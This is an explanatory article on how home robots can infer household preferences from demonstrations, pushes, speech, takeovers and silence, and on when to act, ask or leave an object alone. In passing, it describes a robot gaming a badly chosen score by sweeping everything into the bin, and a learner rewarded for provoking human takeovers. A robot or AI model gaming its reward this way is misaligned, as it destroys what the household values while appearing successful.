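# How home robots can learn a household's preferences without an unsafe trial period

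## What a home robot has to learn, and what can go wrong while it learns

A home robot does physical work in a household, such as vacuuming a floor, putting dishes away or feeding someone who cannot lift a spoon. People differ in how they want this work done, so a robot that does more than repeat a fixed routine has to learn its household's preferences. It learns mostly from the residents, who show it a task, correct it or answer its questions. Until it has learned enough, it will sometimes guess wrong, and a robot with an arm can then scald someone or throw away a keepsake.

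A kitchen table after breakfast might hold a disposable plastic bottle, a reusable steel thermos, a full mug of hot coffee and a child's drawing. A resident asks the robot to clear the table, then leaves the room.

Some of this job is task skill. The robot has to tell the bottle from the thermos, grip each without crushing it, keep the mug level and find the sink. These skills should carry over from one kitchen to the next, so a manufacturer can train most of them before the sale.

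A preference is how a person or household wants a task done when several ways would complete it. A robot clearing the table could put the thermos in the dishwasher, on the draining board or back in somebody's work bag, and the drawing on the fridge or in a folder. The table would be equally clear each time, so skill alone doesn't settle where things go. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tests for robots that handle objects, defines a preference in nearly the same way, as something that constrains how the robot reaches a goal but never replaces the goal. In its example, users attach different wishes to the order "put the mug on the table", and the mug still ends up there each time. One user wants the robot to keep away from a certain part of the table, another wants the handle to face outward, and a third wants the mug on a coaster to protect the wood.

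A safety constraint is a limit the robot must respect whatever anyone prefers, such as a maximum force when its arm touches a person. A resident in a hurry may ask for faster service but cannot raise that limit. The robot may consider only movements that would complete the task and stay within the safety limits, and it ranks those by the household's preferences. If no such movement exists, the robot must leave the task undone. For example, it must leave a mug where it is if the only route to the sink passes over a crawling baby.

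People's words do not always show whether an instruction is a preference or a safety constraint. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* describes a robot that must leave gluten and dairy out of dinner because Aunt Barbara is visiting. The same instruction to leave out gluten would be a safety constraint if Barbara has coeliac disease, but only a preference if she dislikes bread.

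### Why the factory cannot set preferences

A new robot could come with default places for household objects, based on a survey of many people. Housekeep, a collection of simulated tidying problems, includes such a survey, in which crowd workers marked the acceptable places for each object and often disagreed. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) turns their answers into one consistent imaginary user by choosing the place people accepted most often for each object. For pans, that place is the top cabinet, which is a sensible first guess but wrong for homes that keep pans in a drawer.

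Averages also leave out facts specific to one household. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a robot to "put my cup back". The robot may recognise every cup on the table and still not know which one is the user's or where it is kept, because the cup's appearance doesn't show either.

Residents of the same home disagree too, and one person can want incompatible things. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *RobotValues*, generated 8,707 household scenes in which each possible action favours a different value, such as efficiency or privacy. In one scene, a robot has been told to clear a storage area into bins for donation or disposal, but the owner has stopped over an open box of mementos. A factory setting for "clear the storage area" would not cover that moment. The ten vision-language models they tested (networks that take in images as well as text) also had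 default preferences, whether or not their makers intended them. The models tended to favour safety and accommodating people's routines, and to neglect privacy. When a prompt told them to put a conflicting value first, they still chose a wrong action 80% of the time on average. The models were choosing from written options for synthetic pictures, so this figure doesn't predict how a robot would behave in a real home, but it is evidence that an owner's instruction may not be enough to override the defaults.

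Developers typically train a robot's control software once and then freeze it, but the household keeps changing. The owner of the thermos moves out, and the child who never cared about old drawings begins to ask where they went. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after sale, lists shifting user needs, new objects and wear in the robot's body among the reasons a robot's training goes out of date.

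### Where a robot can get its evidence

A demonstration is the fullest kind of evidence because it shows the robot the whole task. A person can move the robot's arm, steer it remotely or do the task in view. Developers already train skills this way. An interviewee in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that someone steers the robot through the task hundreds of times, and the developers then train a model on the recordings. No family will clear a table hundreds of times to train a robot, so a home robot has to learn from a handful of demonstrations and work out which details mattered. For example, if the resident put the thermos to the left of the sink, it may belong there, or the right side may have been wet.

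Corrections take less effort from the person but are harder to interpret. A person corrects the robot by changing what it is doing or has done, for example by pushing its arm, speaking to it or rearranging things afterwards. Suppose the resident comes back, takes the thermos out of the bin and stands it on the counter. The robot can safely conclude that the bin was wrong, but not that the counter was right, because the resident may only have wanted the thermos out of the rubbish. If the robot now puts every thermos on the counter, it has misread a preference, which means it has drawn a wrong conclusion from real evidence.

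An intervention is a correction in which the person temporarily takes control, for instance by grabbing the robot's arm, guiding the mug to the sink and letting go. The robot can learn from when the person intervenes as well as from what they do, since people tend to take over when something is about to go wrong, though they also do so when they are in a hurry.

A robot can avoid much of this guesswork by asking questions. "Do you want to keep this drawing?" is quick to answer, and worth asking about the drawing. But questions take up the resident's attention, and a robot that asks about every object leaves the resident to make all the decisions. Hu and colleagues' system asks its questions while the user is handling the object, and some people who tried it found that the questions interrupted them.

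A robot can learn from observing a home without any effort from the residents. A fridge door covered with drawings is decent evidence that a new drawing belongs there, and a shelf holding two thermoses is better evidence of where a third belongs than any survey of strangers. But the arrangement of objects in a home reflects accidents and laziness as well as preferences. A mug that has been on the piano since Tuesday is probably not there because somebody likes it there.

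### Why trial and error does not work near people

Engineers use two technical terms when they turn such evidence into behaviour, "policy" and "reward function". A policy is the rule or trained network that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Nguyen and colleagues write it as a function π, with a<sub>t</sub> = π(x<sub>t</sub>), where x<sub>t</sub> is what the sensors pick up at moment t and a<sub>t</sub> is the action that follows. A reward function is a formula that scores possible behaviours to represent what the user wants. For the kitchen table, a good reward function would give a high score to putting a drawing on the fridge and a very low one to putting it in the bin.

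In reinforcement learning, the standard form of trial-and-error learning, the robot tries an action, receives a score, and adjusts its policy so that high-scoring actions become more likely. It has to try a new action to find out whether it is better than its current habit, so engineers often have the policy act at random a small fraction of the time. If clearing the breakfast table every day takes 300 small decisions and the robot picks at random in one out of every hundred, it makes about three random movements per breakfast, or 1,100 a year, some of them while the robot is holding hot coffee. In the plain version of the method, the robot would have to spill something on someone's lap to learn that doing so scores badly.

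Scoring the robot is also a problem. A laboratory can write a program that checks whether a dish is in the rack, but nobody scores the robot in a home kitchen. If the manufacturer scores it on something easy to measure instead, the robot will learn to do whatever raises that score. For example, a robot scored on "objects removed per minute" would do well by sweeping all four things into the bin.

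Developers can have the robot do its trial and error in a simulator or learn from recordings of people. Either way, it must keep learning in the home, because the simulator does not contain this particular household. Nguyen and colleagues therefore include safety in their definition of learning after sale, under which the robot may adopt an update only if the updated robot stays within a set of admissible, safe states. This is the right approach in principle, because it sets a hard limit rather than a penalty that a high enough score could outweigh. However, they found that existing systems do not explicitly guard against updates that erode a safety-critical ability the robot already had.

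### Four kinds of harm

Bodily injury is the most serious risk. In the kitchen, the obvious danger is a spilled mug of hot coffee, but a robot arm swinging quickly at the height of a child's face could also hurt someone. A robot cannot reach an acceptable injury rate by injuring people as it learns, so protection has to be in place before learning starts.

Irreversible loss is damage that the household cannot undo at reasonable cost. The child's drawing is worth nothing to anyone else and cannot be replaced. This harm is awkward for an engineer because it has no physical signature. Dropping a drawing into the recycling takes the same gentle movement as dropping in a flyer, so no force sensor will register a difference.

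Most errors will be irritating but reversible, such as putting the thermos in the wrong cupboard or rinsing and saving a bottle that the household would throw away. A robot can safely learn from these errors because correcting them takes a few seconds and leaves no damage. Some errors are reversible only for a limited time. A thermos put in the bin, for example, can be retrieved only until the rubbish is collected.

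An unnoticed error can belong to any of the other groups, but it needs its own name because a robot can't learn from corrections unless somebody sees that something went wrong. People miss errors even when they are watching. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 42% of those who watched a robot arm put a thermos in the trash, when its task was to throw away a plastic bottle, thought it had succeeded. A learning method that counts silence as approval will reinforce any mistake that nobody corrects.

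### The robots in homes in late 2026

Nearly all home robots are simple. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, put 2025 sales of consumer robots at almost 34.2 million, based on a sample of 238 suppliers of service robots (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). In the previous year's data, machines for domestic tasks such as floor cleaning and lawn mowing were by far the largest group (IFR, *service robots see global growth boom*). A robot vacuum has few preferences to learn, mainly where and when to clean, and it cannot pick up a mug. Far fewer homes have a feeding arm, or an arm on a wheeled base that can fetch and carry.

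The federation counted only about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, all meant for commercial use, and noted that humanoids often still need teleoperation, or remote control by a person. Dolejš (2026), in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, reports that a humanoid for the home can do only basic chores alone and needs guidance, arranged with the owner, for everything else. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, finds that the same machine has touch sensing and force control but lacks reliable autonomy, so the hands are no longer the main obstacle.

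Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) measured how reliably general-purpose AI can control a robot. It tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each task, a model got five practice episodes and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and the runner-up in 43. Results varied widely by task. Astra never failed at the toy piano or the abacus, but only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts across all the models, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A home cannot offer a trial period like these practice episodes, which were harmless because they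 were simulated.

Physical robots do worse on hard tasks. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the top language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model costs. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a broader test by the robotics company XDOF, in which Astra controlled a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, 30 times each, and succeeded in 41.2% of attempts. Two months before, an earlier version had succeeded in 19.6%. Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics, which trains robots, told WFTV that many robots look capable in places they have seen before but struggle in a new home with a different layout.

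These numbers will soon be out of date. Playground calculates that if the pace since September 2026 lasts another year, the one in ten will become about nine in ten. But the tests reward skill. In the Artificial Analysis test, a dish counts as loaded when it rests in the rack and the robot's hands are away from it, and a robot may spill up to a fifth of the water while watering the plants, which may concern some owners of wooden floors. A more skilled robot will drop fewer mugs, but it will need more than skill to know what to do with the drawing, and it will also carry out a wrong plan more smoothly.

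### What different kinds of study can establish

Researchers can work out mathematically what a robot should conclude from a correction, assuming people correct robots in a certain way, but they need experiments to test that assumption.

A robot can go through thousands of trials in simulation without hurting anyone, and each trial can be scored exactly. But simulations cover only what a programmer can write down. Li and colleagues test only preferences that fit into a sentence and that a computer can check. They leave out preferences a robot would have to infer from its history with a user, which may be most of the preferences in a home.

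Participants in laboratory studies push real robot arms, so these studies can reveal how ambiguous human teaching is. But the sessions are short, and the objects the robot handles belong to the university rather than the participants. Video experiments reach more people at lower cost. Violette and colleagues analysed the responses of 326 participants, who could lose $2 on each wrong bet about a robot's success. This is good evidence of how strangers judge an error they have just seen, but only weak evidence of how a family feels after the fifth error in a month.

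Physical safety tests check only whether a limit on force or speed holds under test conditions, so a robot can pass all of them and still throw away a drawing the household wanted to keep.

Field trials put robots in the homes of people who need help, sometimes for weeks, and reveal problems that researchers wouldn't think to stage in a laboratory. The trials usually have few participants, often with a researcher within reach, so they give poor estimates of how often rare accidents happen. Consumer robots are used in many more homes and for years, but the companies hold most of the records. The public sees mainly recalls, complaints and reviews, which can show that a failure happens but seldom how often.

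## The theory of inferring preferences from demonstrations and corrections

The same action can have several explanations, so researchers give the robot a model of how people choose, which it uses to infer the preference behind a choice. They call this inverse reinforcement learning because it starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

### The noisy-choice model

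The standard model assumes that people tend to choose what they like best but sometimes don't. The probability that someone chooses option x is

P(x) = exp(β · r(x)) / Σ exp(β · r(y))

where r(x) is the reward that x has for them, and the sum covers every option y they could have chosen, including x. The number β (beta) sets how closely choices follow preferences. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more and more reliably.

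Suppose a resident puts a mug on shelf B when shelf A was just as easy to reach, and the robot compares two explanations. Under "prefers B", a mug is worth 1 on shelf B and 0 on shelf A. Under "no preference", it is worth the same on both. The robot starts by giving each explanation a probability of 0.5. If β is 2, a resident who prefers B will choose it with probability e<sup>2</sup>/(e<sup>2</sup> + 1), or about 0.88, while a resident with no preference will choose it with probability 0.5.

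The robot then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies its earlier belief in each explanation by the probability of the observed move under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After one move to shelf B, its belief in "prefers B" is 0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.64. A second move to the same shelf raises it to 0.76. If β is 0.5, the first move raises the belief to only 0.55.

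| Type of user | Chance of choosing B if they prefer it | Belief after one move to B | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| β = 2 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Never slips | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

A single move to shelf B can raise the robot's belief that the user prefers B to at most 0.67, even if the user never makes a mistake, because a person with no preference would use that shelf half the time. A robot that rearranges the kitchen after one correction is therefore acting on weak evidence. Contrary evidence changes the belief more. If the user with β = 2 puts the third mug on shelf A, the robot's belief falls from 0.76 to 0.43, since someone who prefers B would rarely do that.

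More data doesn't help when two explanations predict the same behaviour. If the resident always moves mugs from the dishwasher to shelf B, and shelf B is nearer the dishwasher, "prefers B" and "uses the nearer shelf" fit every move equally well. The robot can't tell which is right until the resident brings a mug from somewhere nearer another shelf, or until the robot asks.

### Users whose movements are imprecise

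A tremor, a weak grip or an awkward joystick makes a person's actions a less reliable guide to what they want, which the model represents as a lower β. A user with β = 0.5 who prefers shelf B will still put the mug on shelf A 38% of the time. Even with the correct β, a robot will need about a hundred moves, on average, to become 95% sure of this user's preference, compared with about ten for a user with β = 2.

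Assuming the wrong β is worse than learning slowly. If the robot assumes β = 2 for this user, it will treat each mug on shelf A as strong evidence against the preference, and after enough moves it will be confident that the user has no such preference. Developers who tune a robot on their own steady movements could build in this error for disabled and older users, who may need the robot most.

The robot also cannot infer β directly from the user's behaviour, because β always multiplies the reward in the formula. A clumsy user with a strong preference therefore makes the same choices as a steady user with a weak one. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) fix the overall size of the reward so that the robot can compare values of β across explanations, but the robot still does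 not learn how much the person cares.

Some users cannot show what they want at all, and a lower β does not describe them well. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of a person who uses a joystick to teach an assistive arm to carry coffee upright. The arm has many joints to coordinate, and the person's best attempt spills three quarters of the cup. The usual method compares this demonstration with every path the arm could physically take, most of which spill less, so the robot concludes that the user wanted the coffee spilled.

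A numerical example shows the error. Suppose the robot considers two possible rewards, the share of coffee kept in the cup and the share spilled, with equal prior belief and β = 5. The user then gives a demonstration that spills three quarters of the coffee. If the robot thinks the user could have spilled none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it, it ends up with a 92% belief that the user likes spilling. If it thinks the user could only have spilled three quarters or all of it, it ends up with a 78% belief that the user wants the cup upright.

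Jonnavittula and Losey's remedy is to compare each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as slightly noisier versions of what the person did. They proved that a robot that overestimates the user's abilities can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them will, at worst, learn nothing. Learning nothing is much safer in a home, because the robot can keep its conservative default or ask.

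They also ruled out waiting for users to reveal their limits, because people who are trying to teach avoid showing their worst attempts. For a user with β = 5 who can either tilt the mug or flip it over, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

### Learning from a push

A push on the robot's arm changes a whole path, and there are far too many possible paths to list. Engineers therefore usually choose a few measurable features, such as the cup's height above the table or its distance from a laptop, and score a path by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The weights, written together as θ, represent the person's preferences, and the robot has to estimate them.

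Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to push again next time. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, set out an alternative that they had been developing since 2017, in which the robot treats the push as evidence that its weights are wrong. It first guesses the path the person wanted by bending its planned path in the direction of the push, smoothly and with both ends fixed. It then adds up the features Φ along each path and updates the weights:

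θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> + α × (Φ<sub>corrected</sub> − Φ<sub>planned</sub>)

The constant α sets how much the robot learns from one push. After each update, the robot replans the rest of the task with the new weights, so a push away from one obstacle also makes it stay farther from the next one.

The rule comes from the noisy-choice model, with the added assumptions that pushing takes effort and that the corrected path is better than the planned one. It is fast enough to run while the person is still holding the arm because the robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights and doesn't track how uncertain that estimate is. A robot that needs to act cautiously when uncertain would have to estimate its uncertainty another way.

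The rule's main weakness is that it treats every change the push causes as intentional. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup over a laptop, and the owner shoves the arm aside. Robot arms are hard to push in a straight line, so the shove also lowers the cup. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cup's distance from the laptop rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and its height falls from 0.6 to 0.4. With α = 0.5, the weight on distance goes up by 0.15, as the owner wanted, but the weight on height goes down by 0.10. The robot has also learned to carry the cup low, which the owner did not intend. On the next trip it may carry the cup so low over the breakfast table that it hits a thermos, and the owner will not know that the shove was the cause.

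Losey and colleagues fix this by having the robot update only the feature that changed most during the push. Here, distance changed by 0.3 and height by 0.2, so the robot learns only to avoid the laptop. But if the push had also lowered the cup by 0.4, the robot would have learned only to carry the cup low and would have kept carrying it over the laptop. The fix also depends on how the designer scaled the features, since a change of 0.3 in distance has to mean about as much as a change of 0.3 in height.

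Losey and colleagues found that the two rules performed identically when a simulated person pushed perfectly. They then simulated a person who wanted the cup nearer the table but tended to pull it towards their own body by accident. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps when it updated every feature, and 3.56 when it updated only one.

The results with people were less clear. In a first study, ten people corrected a real robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. They needed less force and less time when the robot learned from their pushes than when it only gave way. They also rated the learning robot's understanding of their wishes at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other, but did not find it more predictable. One participant wrote that after a hard enough push it "would seem to fall into another mode".

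A second study, with twelve participants, compared the two update rules. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, the one-feature rule learned better weights. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the height. The rules did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed. In both studies the researchers showed participants the path to teach, and nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds. The studies therefore test whether a robot can learn from pushes when the person already has a precise preference, which is an easier problem than the robot will face in a household.

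Both rules also treat each push as separate evidence. But a resident might lift the arm over a bottle and then pull it away from the laptop, intending the two pushes as one correction. The first push alone is then little evidence of what the resident wants. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the method to sequences of related pushes.

### When the robot lacks the right feature

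Both update rules assume that the reason for the push is on the robot's list of features, but a designer will not think of everything a household cares about. If the list contains only height and distance from the laptop, and the resident pushes the arm because the cup is tilting, the robot cannot represent the real reason and will adjust its weight on height or distance instead. Keeping a full belief over the weights wouldn't help, because Bayes' rule only compares the available explanations and will favor one of them even if all are wrong.

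Bobu and colleagues address this by having the robot estimate β along with the weights. If some set of weights makes the person's behaviour look sensible, the estimated β is high. If the behaviour looks close to random under every set of weights, the estimate is low, and the robot can infer that it is probably missing a feature.

For pushes, they found a quick way to estimate β. The robot works out the smallest push that would have produced the same change in a feature, and compares it with the push the person actually made:

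β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖<sup>2</sup> − ‖u\*‖<sup>2</sup>))

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest sufficient push, k is the number of directions in which the arm can be pushed, and λ is the penalty on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will press straight down, so u is close to u\* and β is large. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but a light downward press would have lowered it with far less effort, so β is small and the person probably wasn't trying to lower the cup. The robot then makes a smaller update when a known feature is less likely to explain the push.

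In the study, 12 people corrected a real robot arm on tasks where the robot either had the relevant feature or lacked it. Estimating β significantly reduced the gap between what the robot did and what the person wanted when the feature was missing, and made no difference when it was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning. The result is useful but limited, because the robot learned to ignore pushes it could not explain but never learned to keep the cup upright.

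The researchers suggest that a robot in this position could stop and ask what the person meant, or carry on with its plan. Asking seems better for a household, because a resident who pushes the arm five times to save a cup of coffee and sees no change will reasonably decide that corrections don't work.

The method fails when a feature missing from the robot's list happens to correlate with one on it. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, but distance from the body was not on the list. From one starting position, some of the paths also stayed away from a laptop, and distance from the laptop was on the list. After such a demonstration, the robot was confident that the person cared about the laptop. Demonstrations that passed near the laptop correctly left it unsure. Such coincidences are common in homes, and a robot can rule them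 out only by seeing the same preference in varied situations.

A low β can mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that the user has a tremor, and a single push looks much the same in both cases. A robot that discards whatever it can't explain could therefore discard most of what a disabled user with imprecise movements tries to teach it.

People could catch more of these errors if they could see what the robot had inferred. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports an experiment with a chair-assembly robot in which some participants got explicit feedback about its learning, on a screen or through augmented reality and touch. These participants predicted more accurately which chair leg the robot was working towards, and the robot made smaller errors, probably because they taught it better. A screen that read "I will now carry cups lower"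 would have shown the laptop owner the error immediately.

### Combining a push with speech

A person who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop often says something too. "Keep it away from the laptop" doesn't specify a distance, but it rules out "carry low" as the reason for the push. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems conference, 2026) combines the push and the words in one update.

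Their system passes the person's words to a large language model, together with a description of the scene and of what the push changed. The language model returns three things: which features the person was talking about, how far each weight should move, and how confident it is in each of those amounts. The system then updates each weight separately:

new weight = old weight + (s × d + m) / (p × s + 1)

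In this formula, d is the change the push made to the feature, m is the change in weight suggested by the words, s is the uncertainty about the words, and p is how strongly the system keeps the old weight. When the words are clear, s is small and m determines the change in weight, but vague words make s larger and give the push more influence. For features the person did not mention, p is very large, so the weight barely moves. In the laptop example, if p is a hundred times larger for unmentioned features, the weight on height falls by about 0.001 instead of 0.10.

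In the main user study, which tested driving rather than housework, fifteen people sat at a steering wheel and taught a simulated car to deal with traffic cones, puddles and other vehicles. The researchers first showed them how the car should drive, and the participants then corrected it by steering and speaking. The error in the learned driving was 0.46 when the update used both kinds of input, 0.57 when it used only the words, and 0.58 when it used only the steering. On a seven-point scale, people rated the combined system easier to understand than steering alone (3.8 against 2.0), but not significantly easier to use.

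The improvement over steering alone is about a fifth. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of more than 70%, but that comes from simulated users, who said things like "avoid the obstacle" that matched the robot's features. With simulated users, words alone did about as well as words and pushes together. Physical corrections were useful because real people's instructions were less tidy. People said "move to the right lane", which is not one of the robot's features, and one told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it.

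In a smaller test on a real arm, 12 expert users guided an object around a block with a hand controller instead of pushing the arm. Both versions that used speech beat the version that did not. Each correction took roughly three to six seconds to process, mostly for recording, transcribing and interpreting the speech. That is fast enough for learning where the thermos goes, but too slow to save a mug that is already tipping. The system still works from a fixed list of features, so a resident who says "careful, that's her drawing" will teach it nothing if none of those features relates to drawings.

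### Copying, drifting and taking over

Many robots have no explicit reward function. Their developers train a policy directly on demonstrations to do roughly what the person did in each situation. This works well in situations the demonstrations covered. But someone who carries a mug well never shows the robot what to do when a mug begins to tilt. A small error puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another error and drift further from the demonstrations.

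In the worst case, a policy that makes one error gets every later decision in the task wrong. Suppose clearing the table takes 300 small decisions, and the policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each one wrong until its first error. On average, about 41 decisions will then be wrong. If the policy could recover from each error at once, the average would be 0.3. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the total error from copying can grow with the square of the task's length, while collecting feedback as the robot acts can make it grow only in proportion to the length.

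The best-known way to collect that feedback is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot attempts the task with its current policy, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the robot got into, and the developers add these examples to the training data and retrain the policy. After a few rounds, the data covers the robot's mistakes as well as the expert's successes. Without modification, the method is poorly suited to a kitchen, because the robot has to keep tilting the mug to find out what it should have done.

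Later members of the DAgger family rely on interventions, in which a person takes over when the robot makes a mistake. Recordings of these takeovers supply the missing training data, such as how to steady a mug that has tilted 20 degrees. Taking over also keeps the mistake from getting worse. This makes the method much safer than plain trial and error, as long as the person notices the problem and reaches the robot in time.

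Takeovers are valuable data but poor examples to copy exactly. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm on three tasks. The people's actions were worse during takeovers than in their ordinary demonstrations, and often differed from what the robot eventually learned to do, even though both approaches worked. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the robot had found a good grasp from the right. A robot that copies every takeover could therefore learn conflicting behaviors.

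Their system therefore uses takeovers as hints. It gives a bonus to the actions people took while in control, which encourages the robot to try similar ones, but which actions it keeps still depends on the reward for completing the task. The system leaves the bonus out of its value estimates for the moments just before a takeover. Otherwise, the robot would learn to get into trouble, because the takeover that follows would bring a bonus.

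### What the timing of a correction reveals

In Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings, people took over after the robot had stalled or lost ground for a while. The robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not the person took over at that moment, although many earlier methods assumed that people step in as soon as the robot does something bad. When the researchers simulated users who stepped in after such stretches of poor progress, six learning methods ranked in the same order as they had with real people. The study had only eight participants, and they were watching a simulation, but the finding is plausible.

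If people step in after a robot's behavior has been getting worse, the period before a correction should contain evidence about what they dislike. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, using 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a real robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Their method turned each correction into comparisons. Before the person stepped in, each moment counted as slightly worse than the one before it. Afterwards, each moment of the corrected path counted as better than the matching moment of the path the robot had planned. The correction only has to be better than what it replaced, so the method suits a resident who grabs a thermos out of the bin and puts it down on the nearest surface.

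They then trained a network to score behaviour in line with these comparisons. Comparisons from after the correction were especially good for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Comparisons from before it were best for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about a second. A network trained on both kinds did both tasks well, and still worked for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

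A robot that could predict when it was about to be corrected might slow down or ask before anything broke, but Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot. Every recording in their prediction test ended in a correction, so the network only had to predict when a person would step in, and the researchers gave it the right destination in advance. A home robot would also have to predict whether a person would step in at all, and it would not be given the right destination.

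### Why silence is weak evidence

Most of the time, nobody corrects the robot, partly because people don't notice all of its errors. If they step in only when progress stalls, they will also let pass many poor actions that they do see. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, a method that models when people take over, found an intervention rate of around 30–40% in a study with a real robot. Those participants were there to watch the robot, whereas a resident who has asked it to clear the table has probably left the room.

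By Bayes' rule, a robot can sometimes learn little from a resident's silence. Suppose the robot puts a thermos in a cupboard with 0.5 confidence that this is the right place. If the resident would notice and object to a wrong placement 90% of the time, silence raises the robot's confidence to 0.91. If they would object only 30% of the time, it rises to 0.59. If they are out, it stays at 0.5. To learn from silence, the robot therefore needs to estimate whether the resident saw what it did, understood it and cared enough to object.

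Facial expressions might supply some of the information that demonstrations and corrections miss. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) reports that people smiled and nodded when a robot they were teaching got something right, and frowned or looked away when it got something wrong. But some participants were much more expressive than others, and some reacted in ways that didn't match what the robot had done. A robot that relied on expressions would learn the most from the most expressive member of the family.

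Repeated silence doesn't solve the problem either. If a wrong placement had a 30% chance of drawing an objection each time, ten independent silences would raise the robot's confidence that the cupboard is right to 0.97. But the silences are unlikely to be independent. If nobody ever opens that cupboard, all ten have the same cause, and the last nine add no evidence.

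## The theory of acting before preferences are known

A robot has to start work while its evidence about the household's preferences is still weak. For each object on the table, it can act on its best guess, ask the resident, or leave the object where it is. A short calculation shows which choice is best, and why the best choice can differ for two objects even when the robot is equally sure about both.

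### Act, ask or leave

Suppose a right action is worth 1 to the household, a wrong one costs C, and a question costs c because it interrupts someone. The robot also needs p, the chance that the user wants the action, which it might estimate with the noisy-choice model. If users always answer correctly, a robot that asks will act only when the answer is yes, so it never pays C. On average, the three choices are worth:

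act = p − (1 − p)C

ask = p − c

leave = 0

Acting without asking is better than asking only when (1 − p)C is less than c, and asking is better than doing nothing when p is greater than c. Here p is the probability that the household wants the action, C is the harm if it doesn't, and c is the burden of being asked, with C and c measured against a benefit of 1 for a wanted action. The table uses p = 0.95 and c = 0.2.

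| Action | Cost if wrong (C) | Act | Ask | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug to the sink | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Put a thermos in the bin | 100 | −4.05 | 0.75 | 0 |

The robot should move the mug but ask about the thermos, because it would have to be more than 99.8% sure to bin the thermos without asking. If nobody is home to ask, it should act only when p exceeds C/(1 + C). That threshold is 0.5 for the mug and about 0.99 for the thermos, so the robot should leave the thermos on the table.

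Nobody has measured C for a child's drawing, but a rough value is enough. At p = 0.95, the robot should ask whenever C is above 4, so it only has to distinguish minor mistakes from larger ones. An error in p does more harm. If the robot sets p at 0.999 when the true value is 0.95, it will bin the thermos without asking, at an average loss of about 4 each time.

The calculation also treats leaving as free, which it isn't for a carton of milk on a warm day.

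### Making mistakes cheaper

A robot can often lower C instead of raising p. For example, it could put objects that look unwanted in a holding box for a week before they go in the bin. If the robot is wrong about the thermos, the owner has to fetch it from the box, so C might be 2 instead of 100. Then (1 − p)C is 0.1, which is less than the cost of a question, so the robot can act without asking.

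Somebody has to empty the box. If that lowers the value of boxing an unwanted thermos from 1 to 0.9, acting is worth 0.755, barely more than asking. The box also works only if people look in it. If one owner in ten fails to notice a mistake before the box is emptied into the bin, the average loss from a mistake rises to 11.8, and the robot should ask first. A sensible design would have the robot show the residents everything in the box and ask once before throwing any of it away, so that one question covers many objects.

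Other precautions work the same way. The robot can photograph a shelf before tidying it, so that it can put everything back. It can throw things out just after the rubbish collection instead of just before, so that the household has days to notice a mistake. It can also clear the mugs while it waits for an answer about the thermos. None of these precautions helps with a scald, so the robot also needs force and speed limits that do not depend on p.

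### Planning with a reward function that may be wrong

A new robot may have no estimate of C or p for a drawing, only a reward function from a designer who never thought of drawings. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat this function as evidence of what the designer wanted. The designer chose the function because it worked in certain tests, so it gives little evidence of what the designer would want in situations the tests left out.

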